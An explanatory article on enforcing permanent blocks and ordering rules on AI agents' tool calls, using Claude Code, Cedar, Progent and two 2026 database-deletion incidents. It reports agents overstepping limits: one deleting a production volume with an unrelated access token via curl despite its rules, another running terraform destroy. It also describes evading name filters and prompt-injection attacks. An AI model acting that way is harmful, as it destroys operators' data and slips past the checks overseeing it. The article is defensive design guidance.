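# Ordering rules and permanent action blocks for tool-using AI agents

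## How an agent's tool calls are checked before they run

A language-model agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by reading files, changing a database, or running commands. The model produces only text, so to act it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The program around the model, called the *harness*, runs the tool and returns the result. Every action passes through the harness, which is ordinary software and can block a call before running the tool.

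A *permanent block* forbids an action regardless of what came before it. For example, an agent may never delete a company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. An *ordering rule* allows an action only after another has succeeded. For example, the agent may delete customer records only after it has made a backup. Two accidental deletions in early 2026 show why an operator would want such rules, and also how an agent can follow a rule literally and still lose the data.

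### The agent loop

In this example, an agent that maintains a customer database has four tools: `create_backup` copies the database, `delete_records` removes the customers who match a condition, `run_query` sends a query and returns the answer, and `shell` runs any command on the agent's machine. An employee asks the agent to remove every customer who closed an account more than five years ago.

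The harness sends the model that request, along with the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool and the conversation so far. Suppose the model replies with a `run_query` call that counts the matching customers. The harness runs the query, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may then call `create_backup`, followed by `delete_records`. The loop ends when the model replies with text and no tool call, and the employee reads that text. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes this cycle. GitHub's *The agent loop* describes the same cycle for the command-line version of Copilot, where each pass is exactly one call to the model.

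On each pass, the model has only the history that the harness sends it. When a conversation nears the model's size limit, Claude Code replaces the older messages with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions, such as "always back up first", may be lost. Anthropic recommends putting lasting instructions in a file, CLAUDE.md, which the harness sends with every request.

The harness can also keep a *trace* outside the conversation, which records the sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results. Ordering rules depend on this record. For example, a rule may allow a deletion only if a successful backup appears earlier in the trace. The *session* is the period of activity whose trace the rule can use. If the rule covers only today's session, a backup the agent made in yesterday's session does not count.

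### Where a check can sit and what it can answer

The *enforcement point* is the place between the model and the tool where software can stop a call. It may be the harness, a gateway (a separate service that relays calls to the tools), or the target system itself. For example, a database server or cloud provider can reject a request no matter which program sent it.

Claude Code lets an operator attach a hook, a script that the harness runs before a tool call. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example in which the model requests the shell command `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The harness passes the tool's name and the full command to the script. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints a decision to deny the call, along with a reason. The harness then blocks the command and shows the model the reason. If the command had been `rm file.txt`,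 the script would have printed nothing. No output doesn't count as approval, so the harness would then have applied its usual permission rules to the call.

A check can give four answers. It can allow the call, which then runs unchanged.

If the check refuses a call, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. This is what the operator wants under an ordering rule. For example, if the message states that no backup has succeeded in this session, the model can call `create_backup`, and its second attempt at the deletion goes through. Trying a different approach is a hazard under a permanent block, however, because the model may find another route to the same deletion. A refusal is a *hard block* if repeating the same call cannot overcome it while the rule's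 condition remains unmet.

A *soft warning* tells the model that the call breaks a rule but still allows it. The model can then drop the call or repeat it on the next turn, which *AgentLTL* (2026) labels "insist" in its statistics.

Finally, an *approval prompt* can pause the agent until a person allows or refuses the call. Anthropic's Claude Code has rules to allow a call, refuse it or ask for approval. When several rules match the same call, it applies refusals first.

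### An instruction in the prompt against a rule in software

The simplest way to get a backup before a deletion is to write the requirement into the system prompt. This often works, but the instruction only affects what the model proposes, and the harness will still run a call that violates it. According to Anthropic's documentation, text in the prompt or in CLAUDE.md shapes what the model tries to do, while Claude Code itself enforces the permission rules, whatever the model tries.

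In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured how often models break instructions they have been given, using the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. A policy document tells the model which reservations it may cancel and which details it may change. The tools do not enforce this policy, so the cancellation tool will cancel any reservation that exists. With gpt-4o-mini, a small model, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool reporting an error. The model succeeded in 29.6% of runs overall, but only 8% of tasks succeeded on all five attempts, so one good run is poor evidence that the next will comply.

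Reddy and colleagues then added four checks that run before each tool call. Each is a short function that reads the proposed call and the current database and returns allow or reject without calling a model. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain (30.8% to 43.1%). Rejecting calls helped the agent finish its work because the rejected write was often the one that would have spoiled the final database, and the model could plan again after the rejection. A stronger model, gpt-5.2, still triggered the checks in 43 of 250 runs. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they call this result only suggestive because they did not repeat it and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points.

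In the same experiment, the benefit of a check depended heavily on the rule it enforced. Nearly all of the gain came from a single check on whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, which was right all 161 times it fired. Another check was right only 5% of the time, and almost all its refusals were *false blocks*, refusals of legitimate calls. In a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already reject forbidden requests, extra checks added little. Similarly, if an operator's database server already refuses a dangerous deletion, repeating that rule in the harness adds little.

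In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) also found that agents broke rules they had been told to follow. They ran five Qwen models on τ²-bench and counted at least 33 calls that broke the policy when calls were unchecked, and none when every call was checked. The zero is almost guaranteed, because the check and the count use the same written policy. More usefully, they found that the agents' task success did not change significantly when refusals came with feedback. The models were small (0.8 to 27 billion parameters), and larger ones may well break fewer rules.

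Sankar and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. On another benchmark, DTap, their check cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Relying on the prompt is weakest against such attacks because the operator's rule and the attacker's instructions both reach the model as text, and nothing guarantees which it will follow.

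The instruction is still useful. If the system prompt asks for a backup before any deletion, the model will often make one, and the harness only has to refuse the deletion when the model hasn't made a backup.

### One rule of each kind for the customer database

A sensible permanent block for the customer-database agent would forbid any call that deletes the whole database or any stored backup. No earlier event makes such a deletion acceptable, so the check requires only the current call, not the trace.

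An ordering rule could allow `delete_records` to run only if `create_backup` has succeeded earlier in the session. To enforce this rule, the check has to consult the trace for both the backup call and its result. A `create_backup` call that ended in a "disk full" error also appears in the trace, so a check that ignores the result would allow the deletion without a backup. The plain English rule also leaves other questions open, such as whether one backup covers ten deletions. Formal notation exists largely to force rule writers to answer such questions.

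Both rules are attached to `delete_records`, so they don't stop the agent from deleting customer records with its other tools. If `run_query` accepts any database command, the model can delete records through it. The `shell` tool can start a database program or send a web request directly to the company that hosts the database. In April 2026, an agent at a small software company deleted data with such a web request.

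### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. On Friday, 24 April, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which founder Jer Crane published a little over 30 hours later. Crane writes that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. The agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, to send Railway a single `volumeDelete`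 request. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the production database, which was on that volume. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest other copy was three months old.

Railway's account, given by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the request and that the token had too much power, but differs from Crane's on other points. Crane had written that Railway tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens limited to a single project and environment, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. He also writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster copies offsite. Railway did recover the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's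 entire database* (2026) quotes Crane confirming this on 27 April.

PocketOS had instructions in place. Crane points to Cursor's system prompt and to his own project rules, and concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". He is right about that, but his evidence also shows a second fault. The rule that the agent quoted back to him afterwards forbids destructive *git* commands, git being a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume with `curl` is not a git command. Had someone copied that sentence word for word into an enforced rule, the request would still have gone through. (The agent's written "confession" is in any case weak evidence of why it acted. It is text that a model produced when asked for an explanation.)

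A permanent block on volume deletion would have prevented the loss if Railway had enforced it for every token the agent could reach. A token limited to web domains would also have prevented it, because Railway would have rejected a `volumeDelete` request made with that token. A harness block on any shell command containing the word `volumeDelete` would have caught this request, but not a script that assembled the request from pieces. Anthropic warns that a shell rule is not a security boundary around the program it names.

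If PocketOS had enforced the natural rule, "delete a volume only after a backup," and a volume backup had completed that morning, the rule would have allowed the deletion, and the backup would have been deleted along with the volume. Railway's documentation says that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and recommends protecting against this with logical dumps, which export the database's contents to a file. An ordering rule would have helped only if it had required a copy stored somewhere else.

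Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, during which the customer could undo them, but the API the agent used deleted volumes immediately. According to Abdelwahab, Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

### Alexey Grigorev's course platform, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering and machine learning. He managed its platform on Amazon's cloud, AWS, with Terraform, a program that creates and destroys cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a *state file*, a list of what already exists. Fortune (2026) reported the accident in March and traced it to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which was the first in a series of events that led to the accident.

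In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes asking Claude Code on the evening of 26 February to add a second website to his existing Terraform setup. The agent advised keeping the two apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Terraform's state file, which lists the systems it manages, was still on his old computer, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and the agent began to create a second copy of everything. Grigorev stopped it partway and told it to find and remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched an archive containing the old state file. When the agent unpacked it, the list of real production systems replaced the list of duplicates, and Grigorev did not notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything on the list, as cleaner than deleting items one at a time. At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the database,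 the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of student work.

The nightly snapshot was also gone. Amazon's log showed that it had existed, but he could not open it. Amazon's support staff eventually found a copy he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

Two safeguards, an instruction and human approval, had already failed by then. In an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev recalls telling the agent that this was production, that it should delete only the new resources, and that it should show him the list first. He had switched off Claude Code's permission prompts, but he read the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and agreed to it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* leaves out his approval and presents the command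 as a step the agent took once it had the state file. The omission matters when choosing a safeguard because, by Grigorev's account, he would probably have approved the command at a permission prompt too. He might have refused if the prompt had listed the production database among the resources to be deleted.

A permanent block on `terraform destroy` would have stopped that command, but the agent could still have deleted resources one by one through Amazon's command-line program, as it had been doing minutes earlier. Deletion protection, a setting that makes Amazon reject requests to delete the database, guards against both methods. Grigorev has since turned it on in both Terraform and Amazon's settings, though he notes that someone can still remove it with a deliberate command. He also no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

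Two ordering rules would have looked satisfied here. The first was "destroy only after a backup". A snapshot had completed at 2 a.m., but it was deleted with the database. The second was "destroy only after a plan". The agent had run a Terraform plan, which lists the changes a command would make, earlier that evening. But it ran the plan against the empty state file, before the archive arrived, so the plan described different systems from those `terraform destroy` removed. The first rule would have helped only if it required a backup that outlives the database, and the second only if it required a plan newer than the last change to the state file.

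Grigorev now keeps backups in separate storage that Terraform does not manage. Each night, a script builds a new database from the latest automated backup and queries it to check that the backup works. In the Rootly interview, he argues that an agent doing development work should have no access to production at all, because a capable model can find a way around a blocked command. He has not done this himself. He works alone, and he kept the old and new projects in one AWS account to avoid the overhead of separate ones.

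## Choosing which actions to block permanently

After his accident, Grigorev stopped letting agents run Terraform. To make such choices before an accident, an operator has to sort every action the agent can take into four groups: blocked permanently, allowed once a condition is met, allowed once a person approves, and always allowed. The operator also has to check combinations of actions, because two calls that are harmless alone can do damage together.

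### Working back from the losses

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the damage an agent could do. It adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that safety engineers use for aircraft and self-driving cars. In its example, an agent that resolves calendar clashes can list events, change an event and send email. A user enters an appointment for the treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the colleagues an email that reveals details of the appointment, although no single tool is at fault.

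The method begins with the analyst listing everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it, and what each of them values. The analyst then turns each value into a possible loss and asks what the agent could do to cause it. For each loss worth preventing, the analyst writes a requirement and then a rule exact enough for software to enforce. In the calendar example, "keep private reasons out of notifications" becomes a rule that every `send_email` call must leave out data private to the recipient.

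The customer-database agent must prevent at least three losses. Records could be lost with no copy left, personal details could reach an outsider, and the company could keep records it should have deleted. The simplest answer, a permanent block on `delete_records`, is ruled out because the agent could not then prevent the third loss.

STPA also classifies the ways a command can cause harm. Giving the command may be dangerous in itself, which calls for a permanent block. It may be dangerous at the wrong time or in the wrong order, which calls for an ordering rule. The command may stop too soon or run too long. Harm may also come from never giving the command, and a check that can only refuse calls is little help there because it cannot make the agent issue one.

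Doshi and colleagues have tried their rules only in a formal model. They described the calendar agent in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyzer searches every possible run up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyzer quickly found runs that leaked private data. With them it found none, and the agent could still do useful things, such as reschedule an event and email the participants. This is evidence that the rules work as written, but not that an analyst will identify the right losses to prevent. Doshi and colleagues also limit the approach to agents with one narrow job, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for an agent that may do anything.

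The checking software can fail too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs safety analyses and finds many of the hazards in the system around the model, such as an unlogged model call or a rulebook that changes between runs. The equivalents for the database agent are a backup missing from the trace and an edited rule file.

### Four tests for each action

The unit to sort is the action, since one tool can often perform several. For example, `run_query` can read customer records or delete a table, and those two actions belong in different groups. Four tests, applied in order, are enough to classify most actions.

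1. Can the operator undo the effect? Only copies that survive the action count. The PocketOS volume backups failed this test because they were stored in the volume that the agent deleted. Sending data outside the company also fails it, since nobody can reliably call back an email.
2. How much can the worst call reach? The answer depends on what the tool and its credentials permit, whatever the agent usually does with them. If the operator can undo the effect and the reach is small, the action can be free.
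3. Does the agent ever need the action? If it doesn't, the operator should block it for good, since the block costs no useful work.
4. Can software check the condition that would make the action safe? If it can, the action is allowed after that condition. If it can't, a person has to agree.

Anthropic gives Claude Code a fixed list of tools that it can run without further review. These tools cannot modify anything; they do things like read and search files. A similar list is a good start for the database agent, but a tool that changes nothing can still expose data, as the calendar example shows.

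The fourth test is easy to pass by mistake. Suppose `delete_records` had a `reason` argument and the rule allowed any deletion whose reason was "customer request". The model writes that argument, so the rule would not verify that a customer had asked for the deletion. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes between two inputs to a shop's discount tool. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, while the model supplies the order quantity. A rule can safely cap a number the model supplies, but it needs another source to verify a fact.

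An agent may need some actions that software can't check and that a person can't judge from an approval prompt. Grigorev, for example, read and approved the agent's proposal to run `terraform destroy` without knowing which systems were on the list to be removed. Such an action belongs with the permanent blocks, and a person should do the work directly, until the operator can show the approver what the action would affect.

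These groups resemble the four tiers that Doshi and colleagues propose: a blocklist, an allowlist, a confirmation tier and a "mustlist". The mustlist holds calls the agent must make, such as sending one email to each attendee after every change to an event. To enforce that by refusal, the harness would have to reject the agent's other calls until the agent had sent the emails.

### The database agent, action by action

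The table shows how the tests apply to the four tools. The limit of 500 customers is an example, and an operator would set it based on the size of normal deletion jobs.

| Action | Can the operator undo it? | Worst reach | Does the agent need it? | Can software check a condition? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `create_backup`, new copy in fixed storage | Yes, by removing the copy | Storage space | Yes | Not needed | Free |
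| `create_backup`, overwriting an older copy | No | The last good copy | No | Not needed | Blocked for good |
| `run_query`, reading | It changes nothing, but a leak is permanent | Every customer's details | Yes | Yes: the database login can only read | Free, with that login |
| `run_query`, changing or deleting data | Only from a backup | The whole database | No, `delete_records` does this | Not needed | Blocked for good |
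| `delete_records`, up to 500 customers | Only from a backup | 500 customers | Yes | Yes: a backup has succeeded | Allowed after a condition |
| `delete_records`, more than 500 customers | Only from a backup | Most customers | Sometimes | In part: it can count the customers, but not tell whether the employee meant so many | Allowed after a backup and a person's agreement |
| `delete_records`, every customer | Only from a backup | All customers | No | Not needed | Blocked for good |
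| `shell`, any command | Often not | Everything the machine and its credentials can reach | No, the other tools cover the job | No | Blocked for good |

The `shell` row protects the data most, because an agent with a shell can do almost anything that the other rows forbid. If the agent needs one thing from the shell, such as the amount of free disk space, a new tool that reports only that is much easier to sort than a shell with exceptions.

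Unrestricted reading is the most debatable entry. It is reasonable here because, without the shell, the agent has no tool for sending data to outsiders. If someone later adds an email tool, the operator has to classify `run_query` again.

### When two rules match the same call

Once there are several rules, some will disagree. Suppose the operator keeps the shell after all and forbids `dropdb`, a program that deletes a whole PostgreSQL database. A developer then allows the agent to delete one scratch database, `test_customers`. In Claude Code, where the shell tool is called Bash, the two rules look like this:

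```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(dropdb *)"],
    "allow": ["Bash(dropdb test_customers)"]
  }
}
```

The model generates a call to run `dropdb test_customers`. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the rules that require a person's approval, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. The deny rule matches, so Claude Code refuses the call without checking the developer's allow rule, even though that rule is more specific. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule on every `aws` command also blocks `aws s3 ls`, a harmless listing, even if another rule allows it.

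Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that Amazon developed, comes to the same answer in another way. Its rules either `permit` or `forbid`:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"shell", resource)
when { context.input.command like "dropdb *" };

permit (principal, action == Action::"shell", resource)
when { context.input.command == "dropdb test_customers" };
```

Cedar evaluates every rule, and their order does not affect the result. If any `forbid` applies, Cedar denies the request. Otherwise, it allows the request if any `permit` applies and denies it if none does. Here both the `forbid` and the `permit` apply, so Cedar denies the request.

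To let the agent delete the scratch database, someone has to change the prohibition itself. In Cedar, the policy author adds `unless { context.input.command == "dropdb test_customers" }` to the `forbid`, and the `permit` then takes effect. A Claude Code deny rule for shell commands has no such clause. The operator can replace the broad rule with one for each protected database, which leaves the next new database unprotected, or move the prohibition into a hook that refuses every `dropdb` command except `dropdb test_customers`. Claude Code deny rules for file paths do allow exceptions. `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. An exception applies only to rules from the same source, so one in a developer's file cannot override the company's rules.

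Cedar and Claude Code differ when no rule matches a call. If the model writes the command another way, perhaps with the full path to `dropdb`, both prohibitions may fail to match it. Cedar still refuses the call by default unless another `permit` covers it, which makes up for some of the gaps in a badly written prohibition. In Claude Code, the outcome depends on the permission mode.

A Cedar prohibition can also fail because of an error. Suppose a `forbid` refuses deletions where `context.input.environment` is "production", and the model leaves that field out of its call. Cedar cannot evaluate the comparison, so it skips the rule, and the deletion runs if some `permit` covers it. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request whenever a rule fails, but then one faulty rule could shut down a working application. An operator can find such rules by checking them against a schema, which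 describes the fields each call may contain. Cedar's validator then reports any rule that uses an optional field without first testing that it is present. Software that calls Cedar can also read the list of errors and refuse the call itself. Similarly, a Claude Code deny rule on the value of an argument doesn't match a call that omits the argument.

Conflicts can also leave a permission with no effect. In an example from AWS, one rule permits refunds under $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. As a result, gold customers can't get the refunds the first rule permits. Each rule looks sensible alone, but Amazon's analysis tool finds the conflict before the rules go live by turning the whole set into logical formulas.

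### Hiding a tool or refusing some of its calls

A block can also hide a tool from the model. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names only the tool, such as `Bash`, does this, while a narrower rule such as `Bash(rm *)` leaves the tool visible and blocks only matching calls. Amazon's AgentCore Gateway relays agents' tool calls and checks them against Cedar rules. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway automatically leaves out any that the current rules would always refuse.

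Hiding a tool from the model makes sense when the tool has no acceptable use. The model doesn't waste turns trying to call it, and never receives a refusal that prompts it to look for a workaround. However, hiding a tool doesn't block other ways to get the same effect, such as shell commands.

For a tool with some acceptable uses, refusing individual calls works better than removing the tool. An ordering rule depends on these refusals, because the model learns from them that it has to, for example, make a backup first. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Progent*, using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the emails, web pages and files that an agent reads. One defence, `tool_filter`, uses a language model to choose which tools a task needs and removes the rest. Their own system, Progent, also checks the arguments of each call. With the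 filter, the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks and more attacks succeeded. Because the filter ignores arguments, it has to either remove a tool that the task needs or leave it open to every misuse.

### Listing what is forbidden or listing what is allowed

A list of prohibitions lets an agent take any action that no rule forbids, while a list of permissions blocks any action that no rule allows. The main difference is that a forgotten permission causes a false block, which someone notices and reports, while a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed until the agent deletes something. PocketOS had no rule about deleting cloud volumes, and a list of permissions for a routine task in a test environment would probably not have allowed it.

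A permission list is also easier to review. Cedar's designers argue that readers have to understand only what each rule says, because anything the rules don't mention is denied.

Prohibitions are useful when nobody can list in advance the actions an agent will need. A general coding agent may need hundreds of commands in a week, and any command missing from a permission list stops the agent or interrupts a person. Doshi and colleagues warn that people get used to frequent confirmations and stop reading them. A short list of forbidden commands lets most work continue, and it may be enough for an agent confined to a disposable test machine.

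Progent is meant to provide the safety of a permission list without requiring people to write one by hand for every task. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and allows or forbids the call. Progent checks the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches. A language model drafts the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An attacker's text could influence those proposals, so an SMT solver (a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied) compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. Progent adopts the new set automatically unless it allows a call that the current set doesn't, in which case a person must approve it.

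In one example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent needs approval to read mail and post to Slack. Once the user's Slack name is known to be `alice`, Progent restricts posting to that name without requiring approval. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

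On AgentDojo, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. For these tests, Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by automatically approving every proposed expansion. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates there needed approval, so the review would not have taken much work.

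Both benchmarks test resistance to planted instructions, which played no part in the PocketOS and Grigorev accidents. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. The same should hold for mistakes. If the task is to delete closed accounts and the agent picks the wrong ones, a rule that allows the deletion tool will not stop it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people often fail to write, and that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second objection only if whoever approves expansions sometimes rejects them.

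The database agent has a narrow job and four tools, so it should have a permission list. Its permanent blocks should still be explicit prohibitions, because an action that is merely missing from the list becomes available as soon as someone adds a broad permission. Cedar's documentation calls a refusal implicit when no permission covers the action and explicit when a rule prohibits it. Only explicit refusals override later permissions. Progent works similarly. An operator can set fixed rules for all tasks, and rules drafted for a single task can't reverse a prohibition among them. If the fixed rules don't mention a call, the task's own rules apply and may allow it.

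### Who may change a permanent block

Anyone who can edit the file that contains a block can remove the block. The agent must therefore not be able to edit that file, and the people whose calls the block stops should not be able to lift it alone.

Claude Code has user settings, project settings and managed settings, which an administrator installs. Neither users nor projects can override a managed deny rule. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* lists the system folders where the managed settings file belongs, such as `/etc/claude-code/` on Linux. It also describes a setting, `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, that makes Claude Code ignore permission rules from users, projects and the command line. An organization can also set the rules in a web console, and Anthropic says that anyone without access has to ask an Owner or Primary Owner. Anthropic notes that deny rules apply in every permission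 mode, including the one that skips prompts. A deny rule on `terraform destroy` would therefore have blocked the command even though Grigorev had switched off permission prompts and agreed to it in the conversation.

Some settings that look like permanent blocks can be overridden. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews tool calls in place of a person, and an organization can give it `soft_deny` rules written in ordinary English. A developer's own `allow` entry can override these rules, and so can a user who asks for the exact action. Anthropic therefore advises using managed deny rules to block anything that must never run. Claude Code applies these rules before it consults the classifier. On a machine with neither managed settings nor a company login, however, an installed extension called a mod can approve a call that a deny rule blocks.

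An administrator can also switch a block off by accident. Suppose the rule against `dropdb` is in the managed file on every machine, and a colleague later sets a default model in the web console. By default, Claude Code uses only the highest-ranked source that contains any policy. The console ranks above the file, so the block stops working without a warning. The `/status` command lists the skipped sources. If the administrator sets `managedSourcesBehavior` to `merge` in the highest-ranked source, Claude Code combines the policies from all the sources that administrators control.

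Changes that loosen a rule warrant a second reviewer but can be hard to spot. In another example from AWS, a rule permits bulk discounts unless the order contains limited-edition products. An editor then limits that exception to orders of more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items, which didn't qualify for the discount before, now does. Amazon's comparison tool labels the change "more permissive". A team could run this comparison on every edit and require a second person's approval whenever that label appears.

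### Making an exception in an emergency

Someone will eventually need an action that the agent is blocked from taking. For example, a team may have to delete a corrupted database before restoring it, perhaps at night during an outage. The safest approach is to keep the block, which applies only to the agent, and have an engineer delete the database with their own login. The agent at most prepares the commands.

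Switching the rule off temporarily is riskier because someone has to remember to switch it back on, and the restored rule may not take effect immediately. Claude Code reloads a managed file when the file changes, but it checks the web console only once an hour. If an administrator restores a block in the console, a session already running may continue without it for most of an hour.

If the agent itself has to perform a blocked action, the exception should name one target and expire automatically. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came through within the previous hour. An operator could write a similar condition for deleting a database, tied to the database's name. The condition has to be part of the prohibition, because the prohibition would override a separate permission. The approval must also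 come from a person, through a tool that the agent cannot use to approve its own request.

The operator should write this exception before the emergency, because AWS ends the open sessions when someone adds or changes a rule of this kind. A new session starts with an empty history, so a backup that the agent made ten minutes earlier would no longer count. The exception also makes the rule depend on an earlier event, so the rule is no longer strictly a permanent block. For actions that an engineer can always do by hand, it is better to have no exception.

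## What a rule on a tool's name misses

Permanent blocks, ordering rules and emergency exceptions all fail if the software doesn't recognise the action when the model attempts it. The easiest way to recognise an action is by name. A *tool-name filter* allows or blocks a call based on the name of the tool or command, regardless of what the call will do. For the database agent, the filter might be one line of code that blocks any tool or command with "delete" in its name.

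Name filters are good at keeping an agent away from whole tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested a proxy that hides the tools an agent isn't authorised to use and refuses calls to them. Without the proxy, three models made unauthorised calls at rates between 48.5% and 68.5%. The strongest prompt, which listed the permitted tools and prohibited the rest, still failed to block up to 37% of adversarial attempts. With the proxy, the rate was zero by design, because it refuses every call to an unlisted tool. The experiment did not measure harm done through permitted tools, which is how PocketOS and Grigorev lost their data.

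### How a name misleads

One general tool can have many effects. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the agent runs every terminal command through a single tool. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, the editor evaluates each command separately to avoid giving that tool unrestricted approval. `run_query` can also have many effects. Even a program's name can be too general. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, Google's *Shell tool (`run_shell_command`)* explains that permission for `git` covers `git status` and `git log`. That permission also covers the git commands that discard work.

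Several tools can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a script that protects files such as `.env`, where projects often keep passwords. The script runs before Claude Code's `Edit` and `Write` tools and refuses any call that names a protected file. Anthropic warns that Claude can still change those files with shell commands, and that adding deny rules for the same paths blocks only some of those commands. The database agent can also delete customer data through three of its four tools, and even `create_backup` destroys data if it overwrites the only good copy.

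Whether a tool call is dangerous may depend on its arguments, which a rule on the tool's name doesn't check. For example, `delete_records` can remove one former customer or all of them. The text of an argument can also be misleading. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, gives the example of a path inside a project folder that is a link to payroll data elsewhere. A check that reads only the path would accept it.

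A program can also do things that don't appear in the call that started it. If the model runs a maintenance script, the filter has the script's name but not its contents. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's file rules don't apply to a script that opens files itself. If a database's tables use cascading deletion, removing one customer also removes that customer's orders, even though the orders don't appear in the call.

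An operator may not know what the code in an outside supplier's tool does. Ravindran and Deochake (2026) warn in *ToolGuardian* that such tools can look harmless at the interface but run unsafe code, and that a tool's description is weak evidence of what it does. According to Google's *Policy engine*, a rule in Gemini CLI can match on `readOnlyHint`, a label that comes with the tool. A rule that allows every tool with this label relies on the tools' developers to have applied it correctly.

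Some name rules fail because a name is written or read incorrectly. Many agents get their tools from Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that supply tools through a common standard. Google warns against underscores in a server's name, because Gemini CLI may then misidentify the server and security policies can "fail silently". In Claude Code, a rule must use a tool's internal name, such as `TaskStop`, rather than the name shown on screen, "Stop Task".

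### Harmless calls that a name filter stops

Name filters also cause false blocks. Suppose the operator refuses any call that contains the word "delete", and the model sends this query:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM customers WHERE deleted_at IS NULL;
```

The query only counts current customers, but the filter blocks it because the column is called `deleted_at`. The filter also blocks every use of `delete_records`, including the deletions the company must make.

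Anthropic's sample script has a milder version of this fault. It blocks edits to any file whose path contains `.env`, including `.env.example`, a template that normally contains no secrets. A single space can also change what a rule matches. In Claude Code, `Bash(ls *)` matches the file-listing command `ls`, while `Bash(ls*)` also matches `lsof`, a different program.

An operator who gets many complaints about false blocks is likely to loosen the rule, which may then miss actions it should block.

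### Parsing a command into its parts

The weakest remedy is to break each shell command into parts and check them separately. One line can chain several commands, and a filter that reads only the first word would miss the rest.

The parser in GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification* takes a chain of commands and returns the name of each program in it, without duplicates. A rule can then check every name, but it still can't distinguish removing a temporary file from removing a backup, because the program's name is the same in both cases.

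Rules in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can match a command's arguments as well as its name. In the example from OpenAI's *Rules*, the model generates `git add . && rm -rf /`, which would add files to git and then delete everything on the machine. Codex splits the line into two commands, applies the rules to each and uses the strictest result, so permission for `git add` doesn't also allow the deletion.

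Codex splits only simple chains of commands. If a script uses more advanced shell features, Codex treats the whole script as one command. OpenAI calls this conservative, and for permissions it is, because a rule that allows `git add` no longer matches and can't approve the script. But a rule that prohibits a program inside the script may also fail to match, which leaves the decision to Codex's sandbox and approval settings.

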